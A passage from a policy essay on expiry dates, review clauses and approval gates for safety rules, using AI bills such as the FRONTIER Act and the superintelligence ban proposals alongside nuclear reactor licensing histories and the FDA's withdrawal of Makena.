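A safeguard can lapse even when it has wide support. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, the US federal government inspected high-risk chemical facilities and required them to have security plans. The programme's legal authority was due to expire on 28 July 2023. A few days earlier, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate and vote, and the authority lapsed.

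The facilities could still hold dangerous chemicals, but the government could no longer enforce the security rules. Plant owners who wanted to cut security spending gained from the deadlock. But the chemical industry's main trade association had supported renewal, so the regulated companies as a group did not want this outcome. The example with two chambers and a president understates the problem, because near a deadline a single senator can sometimes block renewal, which otherwise takes a majority.

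An agency's safeguards can expire in a similar way. President Trump's April 2025 executive order, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, required several agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to put expiry dates on many energy regulations. Existing rules were to lapse after a year unless the agency sought public comment and then extended them, for up to five years at a time. New rules were to have terms of up to five years. The order exempted permitting systems authorised by statute.

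A rule could lapse just because an agency lacked the staff to review hundreds of rules in time. Companies that found the rule costly would benefit, but they might also lose a clear statement of what they must do. In nuclear power, for example, federal law would still require a reactor operator to hold a licence, but regulators would have fewer settled standards for judging whether the operator deserved one.

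### What the FRONTIER Act kept

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office describes it as part of the June draft's broader framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the transparency duties, the licensed auditors and a form of state preemption but drops the three-year terms. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists an expiry date only for emergency orders, which let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model.

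The bill relies on review clauses instead. A Commerce Department official would have to review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which include the developers' own thresholds for deciding whether to release a model, at least once a year. The official would also review the bill's coverage every two years, including the 10²⁶ threshold for computing power, but could only raise the coverage thresholds. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with computing power below the threshold, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

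The change reverses the effect of deadlock. Opponents of the audits could end them under the June draft by blocking renewal, but under the FRONTIER Act they would need the votes for repeal. States would also need a repeal to regain their powers, so deadlock would benefit both supporters of audits and companies that want a single national rule.

The second of these effects may not survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance the revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

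At the start of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, it will die and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers while Trump remains president, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain. In the meantime, state laws stay in force and developers are not bound by the proposed federal duties.

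### The case for putting end dates on rules

There are two main reasons to let safety rules expire, despite the risk of losing them. First, rules go out of date. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may suit one year's models but miss the dangerous ones a few years later, and legislators without a deadline may never correct it. At a conference in December 2026, the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He was criticising a three-year preemption provision, which he feared would stop states from responding to new risks (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If he is right about the pace of change, federal safety rules need frequent revision too.

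But Congress can revise a rule without letting it lapse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule has a 40 percent chance of being obsolete by its renewal date. Over another term, an obsolete rule would do 5 units of harm and a useful one 10 units of good. Suppose also that Congress never repeals obsolete rules but always lets them expire. An end date then prevents an expected 0.4 × 5, or 2, units of harm. If Congress renews a useful rule with probability *v*, the expected loss from mistaken lapses is 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *v*), or 6(1 − *v*). The end date is therefore worthwhile only if *v* is above two thirds. If Congress would have repealed half of the obsolete rules anyway, the end date prevents only 1 unit of harm, and *v* must be above five sixths.

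The chemical-security lapse is a reason to doubt that *v* is always so high. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, has run into similar trouble. ArcaMax reports that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal. A renewal vote can become a fight about something other than whether the law works.

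It is probably better to keep the rule in force and require officials to revise it on a schedule, with power to tighten it as well as relax it. Frazier's evidence shows that reviews often change little, but an imperfect safeguard stays in place if officials neglect a review, whereas it would expire if they neglected to renew it.

The other reason for an end date is that a legislator who would reject a permanent rule may accept a temporary one, and a weak safeguard for three years is better than none. The history of preemption offers some evidence that time limits can win support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Less than a year later, the three-year version in the June draft had sponsors from both parties.

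The draft still had little support. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper, and *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) in the Washington Examiner describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the tech industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The sponsors then removed the end date and narrowed what preemption covered, and Trahan later proposed narrowing it further. These changes suggest that at least some opponents cared more about which state laws would survive than about how long the freeze would last.

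Preemption also weakens the argument that a temporary law helps Congress learn what works. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that states have tried different approaches. For example, Illinois requires independent evaluations of frontier models, while California makes them optional. If federal law overrides these state laws for three years, Congress loses the chance to compare their results before it votes on renewal.

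### Bans that expire on a date

When a ban has an end date, its supporters must win a new vote each time it is due to expire. In November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially, with an exception for research. Parliament has repeatedly extended it.

Deadlock would have let the ban lapse, which would have benefited seed companies and farmers who wanted to grow genetically modified crops. They would still have needed approval for each crop under Swiss law. Supporters of the ban won every renewal, and parliament extended it even after a national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular risks to health or the environment from genetically modified plants.

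That looks like a failure on the learning argument alone, since legislators kept the ban after the evidence had weakened the safety case for it. It looks better on the consent argument, because many Swiss consumers and farmers did not want these crops, and repeated votes let their representatives keep refusing them.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which ban individual models, would expire much faster. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days. Each renewal could last up to 90 days and would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

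To keep a model suspended for a year, the Secretary would have to issue a provisional order and then make at least four findings. If the danger persists all year and the Secretary has an independent 90 percent chance of making each finding (another invented number), the suspension has about a 66 percent chance of lasting the year. If the Secretary failed to act at any of these points, the developer would benefit.

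The tightest deadline applies to the provisional order. A developer could ask for a hearing on the order, which would then lapse no later than seven days after the ruling. The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional order was in effect, and could issue a second provisional order only if the facts had materially changed. The bill would also bar other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A missed deadline could therefore put a dangerous model back into use with no quick legal way to suspend it again.

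Officials might use such a drastic power against a company they disliked, which is a good reason to limit it. The need for new findings would make such misuse harder. But the bill could reduce the risk of a missed deadline, for example by keeping an order in force for a few days after it would otherwise lapse so that the Secretary can finish the finding. Even a valid order is useful only if the developer can stop the model, which a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses.

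### Bans that end on a condition

Some proposed bans have no fixed end date and would last until a condition is met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

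Deadlock over whether these conditions had been met would keep the ban in place, which benefits opponents of superintelligence. This reduces the difficulty Collingridge described, because a ban with no end date doesn't expire before the evidence arrives. But if useful evidence can come only from building the technology, researchers would have to establish safety from theory and weaker systems, and they might never persuade enough of their colleagues. The statement also didn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed, so a law based on it would have to name a decision-maker and a test.

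In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the development of other advanced AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and procedures for reviewing models. After that, developers would need to submit plans before building advanced systems and get final approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

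The permanent ban would end only by repeal, so deadlock in Congress would benefit its supporters. The pause would end when the agency's rules were in place, so opponents of AI could prolong it by delaying the agency's budget, the confirmation of its leaders or the rules themselves. Developers would have a strong incentive to get the agency working quickly, but also to accept almost any rules that ended the pause. A deadline for the agency to publish the rules would limit delays, and deciding in advance what the rules must cover would limit the risk of poor rules.

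The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Even if the new Democratic majorities passed it, Trump could veto it, so for now deadlock benefits the developers whose work the bill would stop.

Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres that would last until Congress passed legislation to ensure Americans' safety and prosperity, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. That condition adds little to the ordinary power of repeal, because a majority that could pass the legislation could usually lift the moratorium in the same bill. If Congress could not agree on AI legislation, the moratorium would continue indefinitely, which would benefit opponents of the data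 centres.

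## Time-limited licences: the case of nuclear reactors

Nuclear power has the longest record of expiring licences for a powerful technology. Every commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence with an end date, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, decides whether to renew it. On paper, the rules are stricter than most of the AI bills in the last section, because each licence covers a single reactor and lapses by default. But the NRC has renewed the licences of 100 reactors without refusing one, and several have run well past their original end dates.

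### Why forty years

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows licences of up to 40 years for commercial reactors. Congress chose that limit on economic and antitrust grounds, not because reactors were expected to wear out by then, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal and Subsequent Renewal* (2018). Constellation's *Nuclear License Renewal*, a plant owner's account, says the economic reason was that utilities usually spread the cost of a large investment over 40 years.

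The limit therefore addressed Madison's worry about investors in advance. With the earlier discount factor of 0.95, a 40-year licence is worth about 87 percent of a permanent one, even if the owner expects no renewal. But the term is more than twice as long as Jefferson's nineteen years, and a region may have built its grid around the plant by the time the licence expires.

Congress did not set the 40-year licence term for technical reasons, but NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Renewal* notes that engineers may have designed some parts to last 40 years because of it. An owner who wants to run a reactor for longer must now show that those parts will last.

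The owner alone decides whether to apply for a renewal, which adds up to 20 years. Neither the Act nor the agency's rules limit the number of renewals (NRC 2024).

### What a renewal review examines

The renewal rules, 10 CFR Part 54, date from 1991 and originally covered all the ageing problems specific to the extra years of operation. After pilot reviews, the NRC concluded that ordinary maintenance already dealt with many of these problems, and it narrowed the rules in 1995.

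Under the current rules, the owner first lists the structures and components whose failure could affect safety. For long-lived parts that don't move, such as pipes, cables and supports, it must show how it will detect and manage ageing for another 20 years. Sometimes the existing inspections are enough; otherwise the owner has to add new ones. It must also recheck any design calculation that assumed a 40-year life, or put the affected part into an ageing programme. NRC staff review the application and inspect the plant, and an independent committee of nuclear experts makes a recommendation. Anyone the renewal might harm can ask for a hearing.

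A separate review covers environmental effects. It addresses many of them in a single analysis for all plants and adds a supplement for each site.

GAO's *Nuclear Reactor License Renewal* (2013), an audit for Congress, lists security, emergency planning and earthquake risk among the subjects that the safety review doesn't cover. The NRC says it leaves them out because it oversees them continuously at every reactor, regardless of when the licence expires. If geologists discover that a fault is more dangerous than they thought, the agency can act at once instead of waiting for a renewal.

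For the same reason, the NRC does not reconsider whether the plant's original safety basis is good enough. In an early briefing on the rules, NRC staff told the commissioners that the requirements already in force at a reactor gave adequate safety during its first term and would do so during any renewal. The NRC also does not consider whether the plant should exist. In the environmental part of the review, it considers only whether the effects are bad enough to rule out renewal, and it leaves the need for the electricity to state officials and the owner.

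This complicates the learning argument, in which an expiry date was worth 6(*r* − *q*), where *q* was the chance that overseers would have stopped a harmful technology anyway. The NRC can order an unsafe reactor to shut down at any time during its licence, and its renewal rules are based on the assumption that it would. If that assumption is right, *q* is high and the end date adds little beyond a check on ageing. If it is wrong, the renewal review is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because reviewers do not revisit questions that ordinary supervision is supposed to have settled.

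Even within its limits, the review has not always been thorough. The NRC's inspector general audited the programme in 2007 and found that 98 percent of 458 passages in the agency's reports did not adequately document or support the agency's conclusions, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear plant safety checks system under fire*. Some passages were identical or nearly identical to the owner's application. The agency therefore had little evidence that its staff had checked the plants, though they may have done so. The NRC then tightened its procedures, and by 2010 the inspector general considered that it had fulfilled the recommendations it had accepted. When GAO examined eight applications a few years later, it found that staff generally followed the procedures, but it did not assess the quality of the reviews.

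GAO also found a review clause that had not worked well. In 1996 the NRC set a goal of re-examining its generic environmental findings every ten years. It started in 2003, then stopped for two years, partly because it gave priority to 16 pending renewal applications. The new rules were still not final in May 2013, and by then the agency had renewed 73 licences under rules that mostly dated from 1996. Staff were supposed to look for new and significant environmental information in each case, but as of March 2013 they had never found any that met the agency's definition.

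### A hundred renewals and the move to eighty years

The NRC issued its 99th and 100th renewed licences on 2 April 2026, to the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California (NRC 2026). NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives*, a table of first renewals, shows no refusals and two withdrawn applications. One was an earlier application for Diablo Canyon. The other was for Crystal River 3 in Florida, whose owner withdrew the application in February 2013 and permanently closed the reactor two weeks later.

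These figures don't measure the NRC's strictness very well, because an owner who expects to fail, or to spend too much on passing, can choose not to apply. Applicants may also fix problems during the review to avoid a refusal. Still, because the NRC has approved every completed application, an owner has little reason to fear the end date.

Many owners have sought a second renewal, which extends a reactor's licence from 60 years to 80. The Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026) reports that 25 reactors at 13 plants held such licences in June 2026, out of 94 reactors in the country. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) gives the same total in late November and notes that 16 of the approvals came in the 18 months to June. None of the 25 has yet run for 60 years; Dresden 2 in Illinois will be the first, in December 2029.

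The NRC came closest to refusing a renewal in February 2022. It had approved 80-year licences for Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, but its commissioners then ruled that the generic environmental study behind the approvals had not considered second renewals. Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants* explains that the licences stayed in force but the commission brought their end dates forward from the early 2050s to the early 2030s. NRDC, the environmental group that had challenged Turkey Point's licence, welcomed the order in *A Win for Proper Nuclear Safety* because the plants would now need a full analysis. The NRC's chairman described the problem as legal and procedural, not as a finding that the plants were unsuitable.

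The order delayed the owners but did not interrupt operation, since the disputed years were still a decade away. The NRC revised the generic study in August 2024, and Turkey Point got its second renewal back that year, according to WQCS's *NRC approves extended licenses for St. Lucie nuclear plant units* (2026). *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the use of a generic analysis of severe accidents in renewals.

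Reviews have also become faster. The NRC's *License Renewal Progress* describes an 18-month target, less detailed scrutiny of subjects already covered by earlier reviews or operating experience, and the use of artificial intelligence to streamline the written safety evaluation. In April 2026 the agency finished its fastest renewal yet, for the Robinson plant in South Carolina, about a year after the owner applied. Faster reviews are less likely to find unexpected problems, though they are not necessarily worse, particularly when dozens of plants have similar pipes and cables.

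The date of the decision matters too, and it often has little connection with the date on the licence. The table uses the dates in the NRC's lists.

| Reactor | End of the existing term | Renewal issued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Lucie 2, Florida | April 2043 | April 2026 | 17 years early |
| Seabrook 1, New Hampshire | March 2030 | March 2019 | 11 years early |
| Dresden 2, Illinois | December 2029 | December 2025 | 4 years early |
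| Diablo Canyon 1, California | November 2024 | April 2026 | 17 months late |
| Indian Point 2, New York | September 2013 | September 2018 | 5 years late |

An owner may apply for renewal up to 20 years before its licence expires. Early decisions help utilities, which need years to plan a replacement, but the NRC makes them before much of the evidence from the current term is available. It has approved St. Lucie 2 for the years 2043 to 2063 based on what it knew in 2026. Several citizens' groups asked the NRC to accept applications no more than ten years before expiry, and it refused. The NRC can still order repairs or a shutdown in the meantime, but those powers don't depend on the licence having an end date.

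### Indian Point and the continuation rule

The late decisions in the table were possible because, under a general federal statute (5 U.S.C. 558(c)), a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a timely and sufficient application to renew it. Under the NRC's version of this rule, 10 CFR 2.109, a reactor owner's application is timely if it arrives at least five years before the licence's end date.

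The rule prevents a slow agency from closing a safe plant by failing to finish its paperwork, and opponents from doing so by prolonging the hearings. But it also reverses the default. A reactor licence lapses if the owner does nothing, but once the owner has applied on time, it stays in force unless the regulator refuses the application, so opponents must obtain a refusal.

Indian Point, about 24 miles north of New York City, shows how long licence renewal can take. Its owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to renew the licences of Units 2 and 3. New York State and environmental groups fought the application, and the hearings dragged on. In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the NRC's generic ruling on the storage of spent fuel, and that August the commissioners suspended all final decisions on renewals. They did not issue another renewed licence until October 2014, according to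 Koch (2014).

Unit 2 reached its 40-year date in September 2013, during this suspension. The reactor kept running even though the NRC was unwilling to renew any licence. Unit 3 reached its date in December 2015. Entergy said at the time, as reported by NS Energy, that NRC staff had spent more than 37,000 hours on the application and that a final decision was still several years away. The NRC issued the renewed licences in September 2018, more than 11 years after Entergy had applied, compared with its normal schedule of 30 months for a contested application.

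New York had refused Entergy a water-quality certificate that it needed to renew the licences for its Indian Point reactors, and power prices had fallen. In January 2017 Entergy agreed with the state and the environmental group Riverkeeper to close the plant early, and the state dropped its opposition to a shorter renewal. Unit 2 closed in April 2020 and Unit 3 a year later. The licences' end date gave opponents an opportunity to challenge the plant, but they secured its closure through the separate water permit and a negotiated agreement.

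The NRC has been willing to waive even the five-year deadline, the one part of the rule that could force a reactor to shut down while its renewal is undecided. Pacific Gas & Electric, which owns Diablo Canyon, withdrew its first renewal application in 2018 because it planned to close the plant when the licences expired. In 2022 California reversed its position and sought to keep the plant open. It was too late to apply five years ahead, so the company asked the NRC either to resume the old review or to exempt it from the deadline. The NRC granted the exemption in March 2023. The company applied that November, a year before Unit 1's licence was due to expire, and both reactors kept operating past their original expiry dates until the NRC renewed their licences.

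### Votes in Vermont and California

Vermont tried to give its legislature the decision that the NRC doesn't make. A 2006 state law required lawmakers to approve any operation of the Vermont Yankee reactor after March 2012, so either chamber could shut the plant by withholding approval. In February 2010 the state senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the plant continue. The plant had recently leaked radioactive tritium, and its owner, Entergy, had given officials wrong information about its underground pipes.

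The NRC renewed the federal licence anyway in March 2011, and Entergy sued the state. Under federal law, only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but states may regulate nuclear plants for other reasons, such as cost. In January 2012 a federal judge found that Vermont's legislators had acted mainly out of concern for safety and struck down the requirement for their approval. An appeals court agreed on that point in August 2013.

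Vermont also challenged the federal renewal directly in *Vermont Department of Public Service et al., Petitioner*, which Henderson decided for an appeals court in Washington. The state argued that Entergy lacked a water-quality certificate, a requirement that New York used in much the same way. It lost because it had not properly raised the point with the NRC first.

Two weeks after winning in the appeals court, Entergy announced that it would close Vermont Yankee. Cheap natural gas had made the plant unprofitable. It shut on 29 December 2014 with more than 17 years left on its renewed licence. The senate's vote may have added to Entergy's costs and uncertainty, but it did not legally close the reactor.

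The 2022 law that kept California's Diablo Canyon plant open lets it run only until 2030, although its federal licences now last until 2044 and 2045, as an announcement by the Governor of California (2026) explains. Any longer operation needs the legislature's approval, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves Diablo Canyon license renewal, extension* (2026). A challenge like Entergy's seems less likely to succeed here, because California presented the extension as a matter of electricity supply and the owner accepted the arrangement along with a state loan. But the plant supplied about 10 percent of the state's electricity in 2024, and legislators may be reluctant to use their legal power to refuse a further extension if California has not replaced that supply by 2030.

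### Taiwan: a date that closed reactors

Taiwan's six reactors also had 40-year licences, and the island closed them between 2018 and 2025 as the licences ran out. The last, Maanshan 2, stopped on 17 May 2025.

The main difference from the United States was that no renewal application was under way that could keep the reactor running. The governing Democratic Progressive Party wanted to end nuclear power, the state-owned utility Taipower followed that policy, and the rules required an application at least five years before expiry. Opposition parties, which controlled the legislature, changed the law on 13 May, four days before the closure. The amended law did not itself renew any licence, but it allows renewals of up to 20 years and lets the operator apply even after a licence has expired.

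On 23 August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on whether to restart Maanshan if the safety regulator agreed. About 4.3 million people voted in favour and 1.5 million against. The proposal still failed, because it also needed votes in favour from a quarter of the electorate, or about 5 million people. If the reactor had been running under a permanent licence and the referendum had been about closing it, the same voters would have kept it open. Because the licence had expired, the supporters of nuclear power were the ones who needed a large turnout.

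Closing its six reactors one by one had also made it easier for Taiwan to refuse renewal, because no single expiry date threatened a large part of the electricity supply. Nuclear plants once generated about half of Taiwan's electricity, but Maanshan 2 supplied only about 3 percent by the time it closed.

The lapse may not be final. In November 2025 the economics ministry accepted Taipower's assessment that restarting Maanshan was feasible, and the company turned to the safety inspections a restart would require. But the burden remains on those who want the plant to run, and a restart is likely to take more work the longer the plant stands idle.

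### Germany: the cost of moving the date

A German law of 2002, based on an agreement with the utilities, banned new reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could still produce, enough for a total operating life of about 32 years. A reactor that produced electricity more slowly could therefore stay open longer. Critics accused operators of using this to keep old plants open until a government friendlier to nuclear power took office.

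Such a government did take office, and in late 2010 it extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In the summer of 2011 the same government withdrew the extension, closed eight reactors immediately and set fixed dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, parliament extended the deadline for the final three, which closed on 15 April 2023.

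All the reactors did eventually close, but the plan changed three times along the way. Each new majority could move the legislated end date by ordinary law. Public opinion, the composition of the government and an accident in another country influenced the outcome more than the terms first chosen in 2002.

The changes were also expensive. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the state could lawfully speed up the phase-out, but that it had to compensate companies that had invested in their plants in reliance on the 2010 extension, and those that could no longer use the quotas the 2002 law had promised them. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion.

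That result partly answers, at least in German law, the question Mark and Scher leave open about compensation for AI developers. The original limit did not lead to compensation. The utilities had negotiated it and had time to recover their investments. The state had to pay because it promised more time and then took it back. A government that wants to be able to refuse renewal without paying much compensation should therefore avoid encouraging companies to invest on the assumption that it will renew.

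### France's ten-yearly reviews

The French government sets no end date when it authorises a reactor's construction, and the operator may run the reactor for as long as it passes a safety review every ten years. In the terms used earlier, this is a review clause, and deadlock favours the operator. Frazier's figures on American agencies suggest that such reviews often change little.

The French reviews lead to many changes at reactors because they are more demanding than American renewal reviews. The state-owned operator, EDF, must check that each plant still meets its existing requirements, which is roughly what an American review does for ageing parts. It must then compare the plant with current knowledge and with the standards for newer reactors, and propose improvements.

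The most demanding review so far covered the 32 oldest reactors still running, which were approaching 40 years of operation. In February 2021 the nuclear safety authority set the conditions for running them for another decade. It wanted to bring the plants as close as reasonably possible to the safety level of the EPR, the newest French design. Among other things, EDF had to improve protection against floods and earthquakes and install equipment to limit the release of radioactivity if the core melted. The authority allowed EDF to make some of the changes several years after each reactor's review, so a reactor could run past 40 years before its upgrades were finished.

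An American reactor passing the same age has to show that its pipes and cables will last, but not that it approaches the standard of a new design. Of the two reviews, the French one forces more upgrades, even though French licences have no expiry date.

The comparison between the American and French systems is closer. The NRC can order improvements at any time, and in March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, it required American plants to add emergency equipment whether or not they were seeking renewal. But unless an improvement is necessary for adequate protection or to comply with existing requirements, another NRC rule generally requires the agency to show that it would increase safety substantially and justify its cost. French regulators have a regular occasion to ask for more, and France's single national operator, which has many similar plants, can design an improvement once and repeat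 it.

Comparing French and American spending would not settle the matter. EDF estimated in 2020 that its renovation programme would cost about €49 billion between 2014 and 2025, but that includes replacing worn-out parts, which American owners also pay for. The French state can also make sure that EDF finds the money to meet a strict requirement, while an American company competing with cheap gas may close the plant instead, which removes the risk without any upgrade.

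A firm end date can discourage upgrades in a reactor's last years, since the owner has little time left to benefit from them. It can also reduce scrutiny. Germany required a safety review every ten years but excused reactors that were about to close, so its last three reactors skipped the review due in 2019 and were less closely scrutinized while still running. When politicians considered a longer extension in 2022, the ministries responsible cited the missing review as a reason against it, so the exemption helped make the end date irreversible.

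France's system has the opposite weakness. Its safety authority can order a reactor to stop, but refusing to let the whole group of 32 continue would have removed a large part of the national electricity supply, so the authority was always more likely to negotiate the pace of upgrades. France closed its oldest plant, Fessenheim, in 2020 because of a political decision, not a failed review, and the state agreed to compensate EDF. For safety upgrades, the standard a reactor must meet at each review seems to matter more than whether its licence expires. An end date is more useful to people who want the chance to close a plant that meets the standard, and Taiwan is the clearest case where it gave them that chance.

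## Staged approval gates

An approval gate requires a decision when a project reaches a particular step, whereas an end date requires one at a time set years earlier, however much the technology has changed since. The developer may not build, start or sell the technology until a gatekeeper approves that step, so the project stays on hold if nobody acts.

An approval gate keeps a project stoppable only if it comes before the irreversible step and the gatekeeper can still refuse after the developer has spent heavily to reach it. Refusing at that stage is hard even for an honest and well-informed gatekeeper. Suppose a power plant costs $5 billion to build, its electricity will be worth $6 billion, and the expected harm from running it is $2 billion (these figures are invented). Before construction, approval is worth 6 − 5 − 2, or −$1 billion, so the gatekeeper should refuse. After construction,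 nobody can recover the $5 billion, so approval is worth 6 − 2, or $4 billion, and the same gatekeeper with the same information should approve.

In this example, an expected harm above 1 justifies refusal before construction, but only an expected harm above 6 justifies it afterwards. Developers who understand this will want to delay awkward questions until after construction. A regulator should therefore settle as many questions as it can before construction, and keep the later gate for those that only building and testing can answer.

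### Shoreham: a licence for a plant that never ran

Nearly all the reactors now operating in the United States passed through two gates. Lochbaum explains in *Nuclear Licensing* (2014) that a construction permit let a company build a plant but not start it, and the company applied for an operating licence as construction neared its end. Opponents could contest both steps. The NRC counts about 100 plants that began licensing but did not complete it. They stopped for various reasons, so the count doesn't show how many the gates stopped.

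Shoreham, an 809-megawatt reactor on Long Island, New York, cost about $5.5 billion, more than any other American plant that never sold electricity. The Long Island Lighting Company conceived it in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late and more than 80 times over budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*.

State and local officials then refused to approve an emergency evacuation plan. They argued that the island's geography made safe evacuation impossible in a nuclear accident. NRC rules required state and local governments to take part in emergency planning, so the agency withheld the operating licence. It did allow low-power tests, in which the reactor ran at up to 5 percent of capacity.

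The NRC later dropped the requirement for state and local participation, and New York stepped up its efforts to close the plant. In early 1989 the company agreed to sell Shoreham to a state agency for one dollar. The NRC issued the operating licence six weeks later, on 20 April (Lochbaum 2012, *Fission Stories #74*). The commissioners voted 4 to 0, and Shoreham became the first American plant to get a licence based on an emergency plan written by its owner (Los Angeles Times, *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*). The owner had already promised not to run the plant at full power until its shareholders voted on scrapping it. In June 1992 the NRC approved plans to dismantle it.

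The second gate delayed Shoreham for years, but the NRC eventually approved the plant after removing the rule that had blocked it. Opponents could still call this a success, because the plant never went into service. Richard Kessel, who chaired the state agency that took over the plant, told the Long Island Press that it would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal. New York stopped the plant by buying it, which is much more expensive than a regulator refusing approval.

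The timing was also bad. The geography that made Long Island hard to evacuate was the same in 1965 as in 1984, and a refusal before construction would have saved most of the $5.5 billion. In the regulators' defence, they tightened the rules on emergency planning only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the company had already spent heavily on Shoreham. A second gate is the place for objections that come up late. But the low-power tests should have waited until the evacuation dispute was over. Running a reactor even briefly makes its fuel and inner parts radioactive, so by testing Shoreham, the owner and the NRC turned an unused building into a nuclear site that someone had to decommission.

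### The combined licence

In 1989, the year of the Shoreham vote, the NRC created 10 CFR Part 52 as an alternative to the two-step process. It lets a company get a combined licence, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes as a construction permit and an operating licence with conditions. NEI, the industry's trade association, says the old process had raised concerns that companies could invest heavily in construction and then fail to get permission to operate.

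The NRC now settles the design, the site and the emergency plan before it issues the combined licence. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that will show whether the company has built the plant correctly, and the criteria the results must meet. The NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria before the company may load fuel. Opponents can ask for another hearing at that point, but they can contest only whether the plant meets the criteria, not the criteria themselves.

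This is close to the approach recommended in the worked example. Broad objections come up before construction, when refusal costs little, and a narrow check remains before the reactor becomes radioactive. Investors know in advance what could stop them. The drawback is that findings made during construction count at the second gate only if they bear on a listed test. If scientists discover a new hazard during that period, the NRC has to use its general power to order changes, which shifts the burden of acting from the owner to the agency.

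The method also depends on knowing what to test for. Engineers can specify in advance how a reactor's pumps and valves should perform. A regulator reviewing a new drug may know what to measure but have to wait years for the result.

### Makena: approval first, proof later

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires evidence that a drug helps patients before a company may sell it. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition on weaker evidence, usually the drug's effect on something that should predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial while patients are already taking the drug. If the trial fails, the approval remains in force until the FDA revokes it.

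Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a trial of 463 women, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Results from the confirmatory trial, which was nearly four times larger, came out in 2019. The FDA says they showed neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies.

The drug stayed on sale for another four years. The FDA proposed withdrawing its approval in 2020, and the manufacturer requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*. The company, Covis Pharma, offered to restrict the drug to high-risk patients while it ran another randomized trial and an observational study, according to JD Supra. Fortune (2023) notes that no other drug was approved for this purpose, which gave the company a sympathetic case.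 The FDA rejected the offer and withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions in April 2023, reasoning that a drug with no proven benefit cannot justify any risk.

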